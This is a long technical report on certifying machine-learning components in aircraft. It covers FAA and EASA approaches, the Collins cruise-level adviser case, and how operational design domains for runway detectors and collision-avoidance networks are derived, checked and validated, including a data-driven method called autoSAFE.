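| Precision | How closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs, both intended (for inputs inside the ODD) and unintended (for inputs outside it) |
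| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the modelling data |

The FAA expects the applicant to turn these characteristics into requirements for each system, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. For the runway detector, a sensitivity requirement might limit how far the calculated runway position can move when the image darkens slightly.

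None of the six shows whether the ODD is right, although two depend on it. If the runway detector's ODD omits water, anything the detector does with a wet runway counts as intended behaviour, and a dataset with no images of wet runways can still be complete.

The FAA and NASA are exploring another approach that addresses this gap more directly. Under it, a developer argues that a product has three "overarching properties", called intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the behaviour the developer has specified is what people want, which is close to what validation means here. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything else in the product causes no unacceptable harm, and the FAA considers this the hardest property to establish for AI. The approach is still being researched, with case studies under way.

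### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, Recommended Cruise Level, shows how the FAA's route works in practice. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD. The paper also covered how the company had collected and prepared the training data, which tools and settings it had used for training, and the trained model's test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method for showing that this evidence satisfied the existing regulations.

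They recorded the method in an approved issue paper. It applies to the neural-network version of the function under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its assurance requirements just because the network was one part of a larger piece of software.

The case shows that an applicant can take a neural network through the existing US process at level D. It is weaker evidence that the process can catch a faulty ODD, because the network's function is unusually easy to validate. The network replaces a known calculation, so engineers can in principle calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs and compare it with the network's output. They can also generate more examples where data are sparse. A runway detector is harder to validate because no formula gives the position of a runway in a photograph,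 and its developers cannot list in advance everything that might affect the image.

The FAA also separates AI that solves equations efficiently from AI that recognises features of an image or perceives the aircraft's surroundings. In its roadmap, it proposes to study each kind through specific applications. Recommended Cruise Level belongs to the first kind.

Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans gives the ODD limits, the DQRs or the performance thresholds that the FAA accepted. Other companies can copy the structure of the submission, but they can't tell from these accounts how much data was enough.

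### Process evidence or evidence about the finished model

The FAA objects that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. This is a good objection because a team can follow a careful process and still produce a poor model. The ACAS Xu networks from the previous section learned from complete tables, but researchers discovered how often the networks gave the wrong advice only by comparing the finished networks with those tables.

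*Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), a presentation by an FAA specialist, assigns responsibility for learning assurance to the developers of the training software and responsibility for the model's behaviour to the model's developers. Under this division, confidence in the training software does not establish that a particular model behaves well.

Some in industry agree with the emphasis on results. Ford told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses, and that pilots do not care whether the software is a neural network. The Aerospace Industries Association also asks regulators, in its *AIA Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation*, to focus on the safety of the whole system. But the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects in Halldale's *Navigating the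 Runway* to "black box" systems whose inputs and processing nobody can understand or track.

The committee behind the standard says its process is meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour before they reach the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA also describes the draft as performance-based, and equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and keeping errors within accepted limits.

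The case for process evidence is stronger for the operational design domain (ODD) and the data quality requirements than for the model. Tests drawn from the applicant's own ODD miss any conditions the ODD omits, but a reviewer can look for those omissions in a record of how the team chose the parameters. The reviewer can see, for example, that nobody consulted a pilot about the runway surface, or that the team dismissed rain without giving a reason.

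Tests of the finished model can also find such omissions if the testers choose the conditions independently. Fremont and colleagues found TaxiNet's problem with shadows this way, but only because their simulator rendered shadows. An applicant has good reason to use both independent tests and reviews, because tests cover only the conditions that testers can reproduce and reviews depend on what the reviewers know.

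The two positions are also closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Data completeness, one of the FAA's six characteristics, is a property of the development data, and nobody can measure it from the deployed model alone. Collins had to explain where its data came from as well as how its network performed. EASA's definition of learning assurance includes satisfying requirements at a specified level of performance. The two sides disagree mainly about how much one kind of evidence can compensate for a shortage of the other.

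Until the FAA and EASA settle this, a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, warn that the cost could rule out the use of machine learning. They want the two authorities to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement. In the meantime, they advise companies to develop components that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. For the domain and the data, this means keeping a full record of how the team derived and reviewed the requirements, to meet EASA's objectives, and measuring the finished system against each of the FAA's six characteristics.

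## How is an operational design domain derived and written down?

Under EASA's guidance, an applicant first describes how people will use the system, then states the conditions in which the whole system has to work (the operational domain, or OD), and finally refines those conditions for the ML constituent to produce the ODD.

### From operations to parameters

The concept of operations, or ConOps, describes how the system will be used. Under objective CO-04, EASA expects it to identify the users, their tasks, how they share those tasks with the system, and the system's known limitations. It also contains operational scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of the system in use. One scenario for the runway detector might follow a crew from first sight of the runway to touchdown. EASA also wants scenarios for degraded operation, such as one in which the camera fails halfway through the approach.

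The applicant collects the conditions in every scenario into the OD. If a scenario has an aircraft landing just after a shower but the OD has no entry for water, one of the two documents needs to change. Werner and colleagues advise comparing the two again whenever either changes.

Next, engineers divide the system's work into functions and decide which ones the ML constituent will perform. In a landing system, for example, the constituent might find the runway in the image while conventional software calculates the aircraft's position. The ODD then needs to cover only the conditions that affect finding the runway.

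Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to the OD wherever a corresponding parameter exists. For the runway detector, the work might go like this:

1. Keep the OD parameters that affect the model. Visibility stays, but cabin pressure goes.
2. Add parameters that arise at the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur.
3. Give each parameter a range and a distribution.
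4. Record dependencies. The permitted brightness, for example, might depend on the angle of the sun.
5. Trace each parameter back to the OD. Visibility has a counterpart there. Blur does not, so the applicant has to justify its range in another way, perhaps with vibration measurements from the camera mount.

In the first step, the team may drop a parameter by mistake, and the ODD will not show that it is missing. As worded, DA-03 covers only traces from the ODD up to the OD. If the applicant also traces from the OD down to the ODD and records a reason for each parameter it leaves out, reviewers can challenge those reasons.

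Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups that can serve as a checklist. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as rain and temperature. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters cover whether the component must keep working with a worn or failed part. System health is easy to forget for a camera system, but a defective camera can cause blur and noise.

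### Narrower and wider ranges

An applicant may make an ODD range narrower than the OD's because the team has too little data from some conditions, as in the take-off example. Poor performance is another reason, and EASA gives the example of stricter weather limits for the ML constituent than for the system around it. The function may also be needed in only part of the OD, as with a take-off aid, which is not needed at cruising altitude.

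EASA also allows an ODD range to be wider than the OD's, but only exceptionally and to improve the model's performance. Suppose the OD requires visibility of at least five kilometres. Adding training images taken at four kilometres gives the model examples on both sides of that limit, which may make its output at five kilometres more reliable. The aircraft is still not permitted to use the system at four kilometres, because the OD sets the operating limit.

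### The domain as a set

An operating condition can be written as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), with one number for each parameter. If every parameter has its own lower limit aᵢ and upper limit bᵢ, the permitted values form a box:

B = { x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i }

With two parameters the box is a rectangle. Each dependency adds a joint constraint R, a statement about several parameters that is either true or false for a given x. The ODD is the part of the box where all the constraints hold:

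ODD = { x in B : R₁(x), R₂(x), …, Rₖ(x) are all true }

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. It calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the constraints the ontology. Its definition also includes a function that generates data from a set of conditions and random noise.

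A collision-avoidance example in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the box alone is too large. The other aircraft's relative altitude, h, ranges from 1,500 feet below to 1,500 feet above, and the time left until the two aircraft are closest, τ, ranges from 0 to 60 seconds. The box therefore includes an aircraft 1,500 feet above or below with five seconds left.

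In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. In five seconds it can cover 267 feet. A near miss requires a vertical gap of no more than 100 feet, so only aircraft that start within 367 feet of each other can reach one. For any time τ in seconds, the constraint is:

|h| ≤ min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

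The limit starts at 100 feet and reaches the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. The constraint removes roughly a fifth of the rectangle.

The removed combinations are physically possible, but Stefani and colleagues drop them from the set that testers must cover because they cannot end in a near miss. Tests without them could not reveal whether the system wrongly gives advice about ordinary traffic, such as an aircraft passing 1,500 feet overhead. Other combinations are physically impossible. For example, a take-off range of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes up to 15,000 feet includes a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. An applicant should therefore record the reason for each constraint, since impossible conditions need no further attention but harmless ones may still need testing.

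A constraint can also be wrong. The one above assumes that the other aircraft flies level, but Stefani and colleagues' ODD ranges let it climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute too. If it does, the two aircraft can close the gap twice as fast, and the limit at five seconds rises from 367 to 633 feet. The original constraint excludes an encounter that starts 500 feet apart, which would then be dangerous. Stefani and colleagues give the correction, which is to add the two aircraft's maximum rates.

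The shape of the domain can cause trouble as well. Some engineers describe an ODD as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Christensen and colleagues object that such shapes cannot represent nonlinear dependencies. A second constraint in the collision-avoidance study illustrates the problem. It keeps encounters in which the vertical gap is closing and removes those in which it is growing:

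| Own aircraft | Vertical gap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet below the other, climbing at 500 feet per minute | Closing | Kept |
| 200 feet above the other, descending at 3,000 feet per minute | Closing | Kept |
| 400 feet below the other, descending at 1,250 feet per minute | Growing | Removed |

The third encounter lies exactly halfway between the first two. Any convex shape that contains both of them must contain it too.

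Some constraints follow from the physics of flight. Others, such as the relation between cloud and time of day, have no exact formula, so engineers have to estimate them from data. Stefani and colleagues warn against treating such a correlation as a cause. A combination missing from the records may be rare rather than impossible, and they would exclude rare combinations only if the certification authority agreed.

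### Sorting data by its relation to the domain

The set definition divides conditions into those inside and those outside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues sort data more finely, because different kinds of data call for different precautions. Their examples come from the take-off case, and most of those below refer to the model's own domain, which runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 15,000 feet:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Main precaution |
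|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Show that the model works on new data as well as training data |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Test the limit and monitor extreme values in flight |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the function must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Test the combination and monitor extreme values in flight |
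| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet | Keep it out of the training data |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Detect it and use another function |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 | Check the data and compare independent sensors |
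| Novelty | Inside the domain only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | Look for missing parameters during development |

Kaakai and colleagues first define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, and later as having two or more. The first definition would make every edge case a corner case, and their examples fit the second.

An input's category depends on which domain an engineer is considering. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. The constituent therefore has to accept this input without passing it to the model, perhaps by using a conventional calculation instead. If an input is also outside the constituent's domain, the surrounding subsystem has to intercept it. Writing separate domains for the model and the constituent helps engineers decide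 which safeguards each part of the system needs.

The system may also need a safeguard for nominal data. Testing may reveal inputs on which the model performs badly, and these may also occur in flight. The system can detect them and replace the model's output.

Inliers and novelties are harder to handle because they look like nominal data. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 in the training data, the model may learn to give a control value at 2,000 feet that is suited to 20,000 feet. In flight, comparison with a second altitude source that does not share the error can reveal a similar mistake.

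No such comparison is available for a novelty. In the take-off example, the domain has entries for speed and altitude but not for air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model can then receive normal-looking speed and altitude values that correspond to different conditions from the same values in its training data. As with the wet runway, a monitor that checks only the listed parameters would raise no alarm. Limits on the model's output may catch some of the resulting errors, but Kaakai and colleagues rely mainly on a thorough search for parameters during development.

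Their figures exaggerate the effect. In their example, the model responds at Mach 0.3 as if the speed were Mach 0.225, a quarter lower. At 14,000 feet, air 30 degrees Celsius warmer than usual would change the Mach number by only about 5 per cent. Whether an error of that size matters would depend on the function.

### The contrast with road vehicles

The ODD comes from the car industry, where engineers usually develop it through scenarios. A scenario is a series of scenes, each with its own parameter values and sensor data. Christensen and colleagues give the example of driving on a rainy night, which limits the time to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and requires rain and cloud. Engineers can narrow such a scenario to exact starting values and run it as a test.

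Kaakai and colleagues start instead from the individual inputs to the model. This suits machine learning because engineers can sort every training example and in-flight input into the same categories. They also doubt that aviation can adopt the road standards directly, since aviation has stricter assurance requirements and its own established processes for safety assessment and system development.

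Their approach still needs scenarios, because a list of separate data points cannot easily show that a condition developed gradually or that one event followed another. For instance, if a taxiing aircraft moves from sunlight into the shadow of a terminal, each image may be acceptable by itself, but the sudden change may still disrupt the steering. In aviation, scenarios stay in the ConOps, so an applicant can use them to find conditions and then use the data categories to decide how to handle each input.

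### A collision-avoidance system from start to finish

Werner and colleagues applied the whole sequence to PYCASX, a research system inspired by the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. One of its learned components advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other advises turns. In the ConOps, the system is a last resort for aircraft en route in one class of European airspace. Both aircraft in an encounter broadcast their GPS positions by radio. The pilot decides whether it is safe to follow the advice.

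To find the conditions for the OD, the team adapted a six-layer model that car engineers use to break down a traffic scene. The resulting table has 37 entries under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as the type of airspace, environment includes weather and radio links, and dynamic elements are the two aircraft. The team marked each entry as included or excluded. For example, the OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather.

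The table format comes from ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard, as does the rule that anything missing from the table is treated as having no effect on the system. Under this rule, leaving water out of a runway detector's OD would imply that water makes no difference. Werner and colleagues say that developers must validate such assumptions.

The team then assigned only the choice of advice to the learned components, leaving detection and the cockpit display to conventional equipment. It asked whether each OD entry set a physical range or influenced how aircraft behave. It dropped latitude and longitude because the components can resolve a conflict anywhere, and terrain because a separate ground-warning system handles it. It kept the flight rules because they affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters appear in the data.

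Some OD entries had to be converted into the quantities the components use. The climb-and-descend component uses the difference in altitude between the aircraft, so the team replaced absolute altitude with relative altitude. It derived the range from the OD's maximum vertical rate and the longest warning time. Two aircraft closing vertically, each at 5,000 feet per minute, together cover 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, which is the ODD's limit. Similarly, for the turning component, two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 600 knots, together cover 20 nautical miles in a minute. This matches both the ODD's distance limit of 122,000 feet and the OD's minimum radio range. Recording these calculations lets a reviewer check the limits.

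The team also drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter, which led them to add the pilot's reaction time to the ODD. They added GPS error after reviewing the sensors, then set both values to zero. Zero reaction time is unrealistic, and at the maximum closing rate, a five-second delay would reduce the aircraft's vertical separation by more than 800 feet. Still, listing the values as zero is better than leaving them out, because a reviewer can see the assumptions and object to them.

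The MLEAP Consortium's earlier ODD for ACAS Xu had six parameters: the time left, the distance, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The table for PYCASX's turning component has 18 entries, although the accompanying text gives the number as 16. One addition is the type of aircraft, without which a data team could include helicopters. Another is the ability to turn at three degrees per second or faster, because the ODD would otherwise admit aircraft that cannot fly the recommended turn in time.

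The longer table also gives units, which the six-parameter version lacks. Werner and colleagues reproduce the shorter version with speeds in feet per minute, which would make the upper limit of 1,200 about 12 knots, far too slow for an airliner. In feet per second, it would be about 711 knots, which is much more plausible. A data team working from the table without units could make the same mistake.

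The PYCASX ODD has more entries than the earlier one but is still incomplete. It covers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, while the earlier one extends to 101 seconds. Its column for distributions is mostly blank because the team planned to fill it in after collecting data. The team judged that it had fully met the part of DA-03 on tracing but only partially met the part on defining parameters.

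The table also cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, or a condition that changes over time, so it describes only the box. For example, it allows a relative altitude of 10,000 feet with one second left, although the calculation behind that limit would give only 167 feet. Werner and colleagues suggest moving to a formal modelling language, which would let software check the specification for contradictions but would be harder for pilots and other non-specialists to read.

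### Conditions that resist numbers

Collision avoidance is relatively easy to specify because a few numbers describe most of an encounter. For computer vision, EASA expects applicants to define some parameters by their meaning, such as the background of a runway image, because ranges of pixel values are not enough to define them. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains a million numbers, each typically between 0 and 255. Those ranges allow every possible image of that size, including random dots, and nobody knows how to write constraints that would leave only views of runways.

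A short list of physical parameters has the opposite problem, because two images can have the same distance, sun angle and visibility but show different surroundings. Under the definition by Christensen and colleagues, anything the parameters leave out counts as noise. Treating the background as noise is reasonable only if the background does not affect the model, but a detector trained on data from a few airports may have learned to rely on it.

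Some descriptive conditions can be converted into numbers. For example, Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing "time of day" with ranges of light intensity, which works because light levels have a natural order. Their method does not cover purely categorical parameters, such as forest, snow, city and sea, which have no such order.

An applicant can still list the categories, but each one needs a definition. If the ODD includes "urban" backgrounds, a data team has to know whether a few warehouses among fields count as urban. Sample images of borderline cases would help annotators apply the definition consistently.

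Werner and colleagues also recommend considering whether each visual feature is necessary for the task, helpful, irrelevant, or a possible cause of false detections. For example, a runway detector might mistake a straight motorway for a runway, which would be a reason to include motorways in the data. But developers cannot be sure which features a network will use, so classifying them remains a matter of judgement. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* adds a second ODD, at image level, to the system-level description.

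A condition can belong in the ODD even if no sensor on the aircraft measures it. For example, a data team can record snow on the ground from an airport weather report, then check that the data set includes snow. In flight, the detector would receive only the image, so the system would need another way to tell whether the snow was within the permitted conditions.

These difficulties come partly from the choice of machine learning, which, as Dario and colleagues point out, engineers often use because they cannot fully specify the operational domain. For a camera-based component, the written ODD can set limits on measurable conditions and name the kinds of background to include, but the training images still have to define the rest.

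## How can the domain be shown to be correct and complete?

An ODD is correct if each of its parameters, ranges and dependencies fits the intended function of the ML constituent. It is complete if no condition that changes the model's performance is missing. Taken literally, this definition of completeness is impossible to meet, because almost any change in an image slightly alters a neural network's output. Werner and colleagues use a more workable criterion for the OD and regard it as incomplete if it lacks a safety-relevant attribute. By the same criterion, the runway detector's ODD would be incomplete if an unlisted condition could push the error past its limit while every listed parameter stayed within range.

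Completeness is the harder of the two to check, because it requires a search, and every search method overlooks certain kinds of error.

Whether the domain is correct and complete also depends on the trained model. Shadows disturbed TaxiNet but tyre marks barely affected it, and a different network trained for the same task might be sensitive to tyre marks. A search that finishes before training can therefore give only a provisional answer. EASA's objectives allow for a second check. Under DA-07, the applicant validates the domain before data collection. Under DM-08, as Christensen and colleagues quote it, the applicant later confirms "the appropriateness of the defined ODD".

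### Expert review

Under DA-07, the applicant must validate everything it has captured so far for the ML constituent, including the functional, safety and operational requirements, the ODD, the DQRs, the data processing requirements, and the preliminary architecture. EASA considers that traditional system development methods, such as ARP4754B, already cover this step. However, Kaakai and colleagues noted in 2023 that aviation standards contained no process for developing and validating an ML constituent's ODD. An applicant therefore knows who should carry out the review but has little official guidance on how to do it.

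Besides checking parameters, ranges and dependencies, the system and ML specialists whom EASA wants on the review should examine conditions that the ODD defines by their meaning, such as the weather, the period of the year or the structure of the airspace. "Winter", for example, may refer to snow on the ground, bare trees or a low sun, and its months differ between Europe and Australia. The reviewers should find out what the team meant and replace any word that an annotator could misread.

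The other task is to keep the OD, the ODD and the functional requirements consistent, including after later changes. If a functional requirement requires the detector to find the runway from six kilometres away but the ODD's distance range ends at five, either the requirement or the ODD is wrong.

Experts are good at finding errors that conflict with their experience, such as a speed limit that excludes freighters or a combination of values that cannot occur. They are less reliable at judging what will disturb a network, as the tyre marks showed. The applicant's document can also narrow their attention, because a reviewer given a list of 18 conditions may check only those. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing their own lists before reading the applicant's.

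### Tracing and hazard analysis

Tracing from the OD to the ODD reveals conditions that the team dropped, and tracing in the other direction reveals ODD entries with no operational reason. But a link between two entries does not show that their ranges agree. Dario and colleagues point out that the boundaries of a system-level ODD do not always match those in the data.

Engineers have to check the conversion from OD to ODD limits as well as the trace link between them. Suppose, for example, that visibility means the distance at which haze reduces an object's contrast to 5 per cent of its original value. If visibility is five kilometres, a runway keeps about 55 per cent of its contrast at one kilometre and about 17 per cent at three. An ODD that required at least 30 per cent would trace to the OD's visibility limit but still exclude the view from three kilometres. Tracing in either direction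 also cannot reveal a condition that is missing from both documents.

Hazard analysis can find such a condition because it starts from a possible harm and works back to its causes. For the runway detector, the harm might be a misplaced box shortly before landing. Werner and colleagues suggest mapping the signal's path to the sensor so that developers notice everything that affects it. Light from the sun passes through cloud, reflects off the runway, crosses the air in front of the aircraft, and goes through a window and a lens before it reaches the image sensor. An analyst following this path would consider water, snow and rubber deposits on the runway, and ice, dirt and raindrops on the window. An ODD based only on weather reports could easily omit the window conditions.

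Kaakai and colleagues propose a complementary analysis that uses their categories of data. For each category, engineers ask how such an input could affect the model, the constituent and the subsystem, and then decide what requirements or safeguards they need. For novelties, the analysis shows that a missing parameter would be dangerous, but not which one is missing.

Hazard analysis works best for conditions that act through a physical mechanism an analyst can imagine. It is less effective at finding accidental associations in the training data. An analyst might suspect that the detector relies on the background, but could not list every terminal, road or hangar it might have learned to use.

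### Simulation and recorded operations

Simulation lets engineers see how the machine-learning model reacts. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a framework under development at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers model the ODD with its constraints and dependencies, and the framework generates scenarios inside the domain and at its edges. A simulator then renders conditions such as rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. Torens and Gupta intend to use the outcomes to refine the ODD's parameters, but they give no results yet.

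Tests at the edges of the domain mainly check its ranges. If a runway detector's errors rise sharply at distances below the specified maximum, the range is too wide for that model. If the detector remains accurate beyond the maximum, the range may be narrower than necessary. Neither result shows what distance the landing system needs, which has to be derived from the intended function.

The number of corners also grows quickly. A domain with 18 numerical parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of limits before constraints remove any. Failures can occur far from any edge. TaxiNet had trouble with afternoon shadows in the middle of the day and with the crossing runway partway along the route. Engineers therefore need to vary several parameters together throughout the domain, though they can still find only the effects that the simulator reproduces.

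A new component has no service history before certification, but developers can check its ODD against records from aircraft that have flown the same routes and approaches without it. In the take-off example, speed records from freighters would have contradicted the limit of Mach 0.4. Records can also expose a false dependency if they repeatedly show a combination defined as impossible in the ODD. Werner and colleagues recommend using additional data sets in this way during validation. They advise using existing data to discover new attributes, but warn against simply generating the ODD from it, because the data may not represent the component's full operating environment.

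Archived flight data can reveal gaps in the ODD only for conditions that someone recorded. If the data have no entry for the runway surface, they will not show that wet runways are missing from the ODD, although weather reports for the same airports might. An archive may also be too small to include rare conditions. If a condition occurs independently on one flight in 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that an archive of 500 flights contains no example of it.

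### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues go further and construct the ODD itself from recorded conditions. Their method, implemented in a tool called autoSAFE, treats each condition as a point with one coordinate per parameter. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the conditions known to be acceptable, for use in step 5.
2. Merge the remaining records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish.
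3. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. Its value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wider where points lie close together and narrower around isolated points.
4. If some records are known to lie outside the domain, shrink the most influential functions until each of these records scores below a chosen limit.
5. Use the conditions set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold, so that it excludes no more than an agreed share of similar conditions in future.

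To score a new condition x, the method combines the values α₁(x), α₂(x), …, α_N(x) of all N functions:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

The condition belongs to the derived domain if α(x) reaches the threshold. For example, if two recorded points each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.9923, the value the method produced in one of the tests below, the condition would need six such points.

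Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shapes they knew. On a banana-shaped domain, the derived region and the true one overlapped by 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest convex shape around the same data scored only 0.338, because it filled in the curve. In two dimensions, the method roughly matched the best of several established statistical techniques. Its particular advantage for certification is that the same records produce the same domain regardless of their order. However, in a sparse five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold, the overlap never exceeded 0.029 with the standard width setting.

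They then applied the method to two collision-avoidance components like those in PYCASX. For each one, they generated a million test points in and around a known ODD and allowed the method to exclude 10 per cent of conditions like those in the records:

| Result | Climb-and-descend component | Turning component |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
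| Accepted points that were inside it (precision) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points inside it that the method accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method rarely accepted a condition from outside the known ODD, but it rejected about 41 per cent of the valid test points for one component and 54 per cent for the other. These rates are consistent with the 10 per cent allowance, which applies to future conditions that resemble the records. Many valid test points did not resemble them, because the recorded states never reached large parts of the known ODD.

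High precision is also weak evidence that the method can discover dependencies in aviation data, since both known ODDs were simple boxes without joint constraints. In a separate, more informative experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the climb-and-descend data and tested points from it. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of them, compared with 4.2 per cent for autoSAFE. When autoSAFE also received examples marked as outside the domain, its error fell to 0.55 per cent.

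Such a method cannot discover the importance of a parameter that never varies in the data. In every climb-and-descend record, the other aircraft flew level. Its vertical speed could not help separate one condition from another, so Christensen and colleagues left it out of the calculation. The derived domain therefore does not include it, and a monitor based on that domain would not detect the other aircraft starting to climb. Someone who knows how aircraft behave has to add the parameter.

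The method also cannot determine whether a condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay in the domain if they appear among the accepted records, and that valid conditions are left out if nobody recorded them. If they had applied the method to taxiing records that included clear afternoons, the domain would have included those afternoons even though TaxiNet failed in them. The researchers did not test the effect of mislabelled records or of a change in conditions between development and operation.

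They present the result as support for DA-07, which Proposed Issue 03 renumbers SURK-DA-07, and say that it can focus expert review but cannot replace it. The applicant should therefore write the ODD independently and then compare it with the derived one. If the written ODD covers conditions missing from the records, reviewers can ask whether those conditions are impossible, rare or unrecorded. Reviewers can also check whether the written range is too narrow or the data are faulty when the records extend beyond the written ODD.

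### Shrinking the domain until the model passes

EASA lets an applicant limit the ODD to conditions in which the model performs as required. An applicant could therefore exclude night, haze and long distances until only easy images remain and the model passes.

A condition removed from the ODD remains in the OD, so another part of the system must handle it. Suppose a landing system must work in visibility down to two kilometres, but its detector performs well only above four. The new four-kilometre limit is a derived requirement. Under DA-08, the applicant must document that it has passed all such requirements to the system engineers and the safety assessment. Under DA-09, it must document that it has validated them and determined their effect on the system requirements and the safety assessment. EASA also wants the applicant to identify the function each derived requirement supports, so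 that the requirement receives the right failure classification.

The safety engineers then have to decide how the system will recognise visibility below four kilometres and what will guide the aircraft instead. If the crew would have to take over too often, or too close to the ground, the engineers can reject the new limit. Each exclusion also makes the product less useful, so the applicant has a commercial reason to limit exclusions.

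*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) shows how a component can flag inputs outside its domain. The model estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The ML constituent must also output a validity flag, which is true only when the inputs lie inside the ODD. Other systems can then disregard an estimate flagged false, but designers must still decide what those systems will use instead.

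This safeguard fails if the system cannot recognise the excluded condition. An applicant might exclude wet runways, but a validity flag cannot enforce the exclusion unless something on board detects water or the crew receives a reliable report and acts on it. The safeguard also fails if the applicant removes the condition from the OD, because the two documents will then match and no derived requirement will appear. A reviewer can detect the removal by comparing the OD with its earlier versions and with the operational scenarios.

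A team can also shrink the tested domain without changing either document. EASA's guidance on data preparation allows developers to remove some outliers, but separately warns that removing "presupposed outliers" can introduce errors. If a team discards hazy images as outliers while the ODD still includes haze, the tested domain becomes smaller than the written one. DA-08 and DA-09 do not apply to this change because nobody has written a new limit. The reviewer therefore needs a record of every discarded image and the reason for discarding it.

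Even an openly documented exclusion can make a test result misleading. Suppose a detector's true failure rate is 5 per cent throughout the ODD, and a team divides the ODD into 20 regions and tests 100 images in each. Chance alone will make some regions look worse than others. If the team removes the five worst, the measured failure rate across the remaining 15 will typically fall to about 4 per cent, although the detector has not improved. The applicant should be able to give an engineering reason for each new boundary and should retest the model on fresh data.

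### When to stop looking

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it "inherently impossible" to define an ODD that describes every situation a road vehicle will face. Even on a motorway, designers might overlook extreme weather or a cyclist who is not allowed to be there. The same difficulty applies to a camera on an aircraft. To prove that no relevant condition is missing, an applicant would need an independent list of everything that could affect the model, and no such list exists. Each search that finds no missing conditions makes omissions less likely, but only those of the kind it could have found.

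Engineers can come closer to proving that the domain is correct and complete when a component reproduces a known calculation, as Collins's altitude adviser does, but they still have to show that the calculation accounts for the right conditions.

EASA's suggestion to stop once the model reaches its performance targets is a poor rule for completeness on its own. The detector tested only on dry runways could meet every target, and shrinking the domain makes the targets easier to reach. A reviewer should also ask for a rule about the search itself, which the applicant sets before seeing the test results.

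Such a rule could require two groups to list relevant conditions independently, and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many both missed. If one group finds 20 conditions, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the groups have found 23 different conditions. The standard estimate of the total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24, which suggests about one is still missing. This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that all conditions are equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to miss the same obscure conditions, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It can justify more searching, but an estimate of zero missing conditions would not prove that the list is complete.

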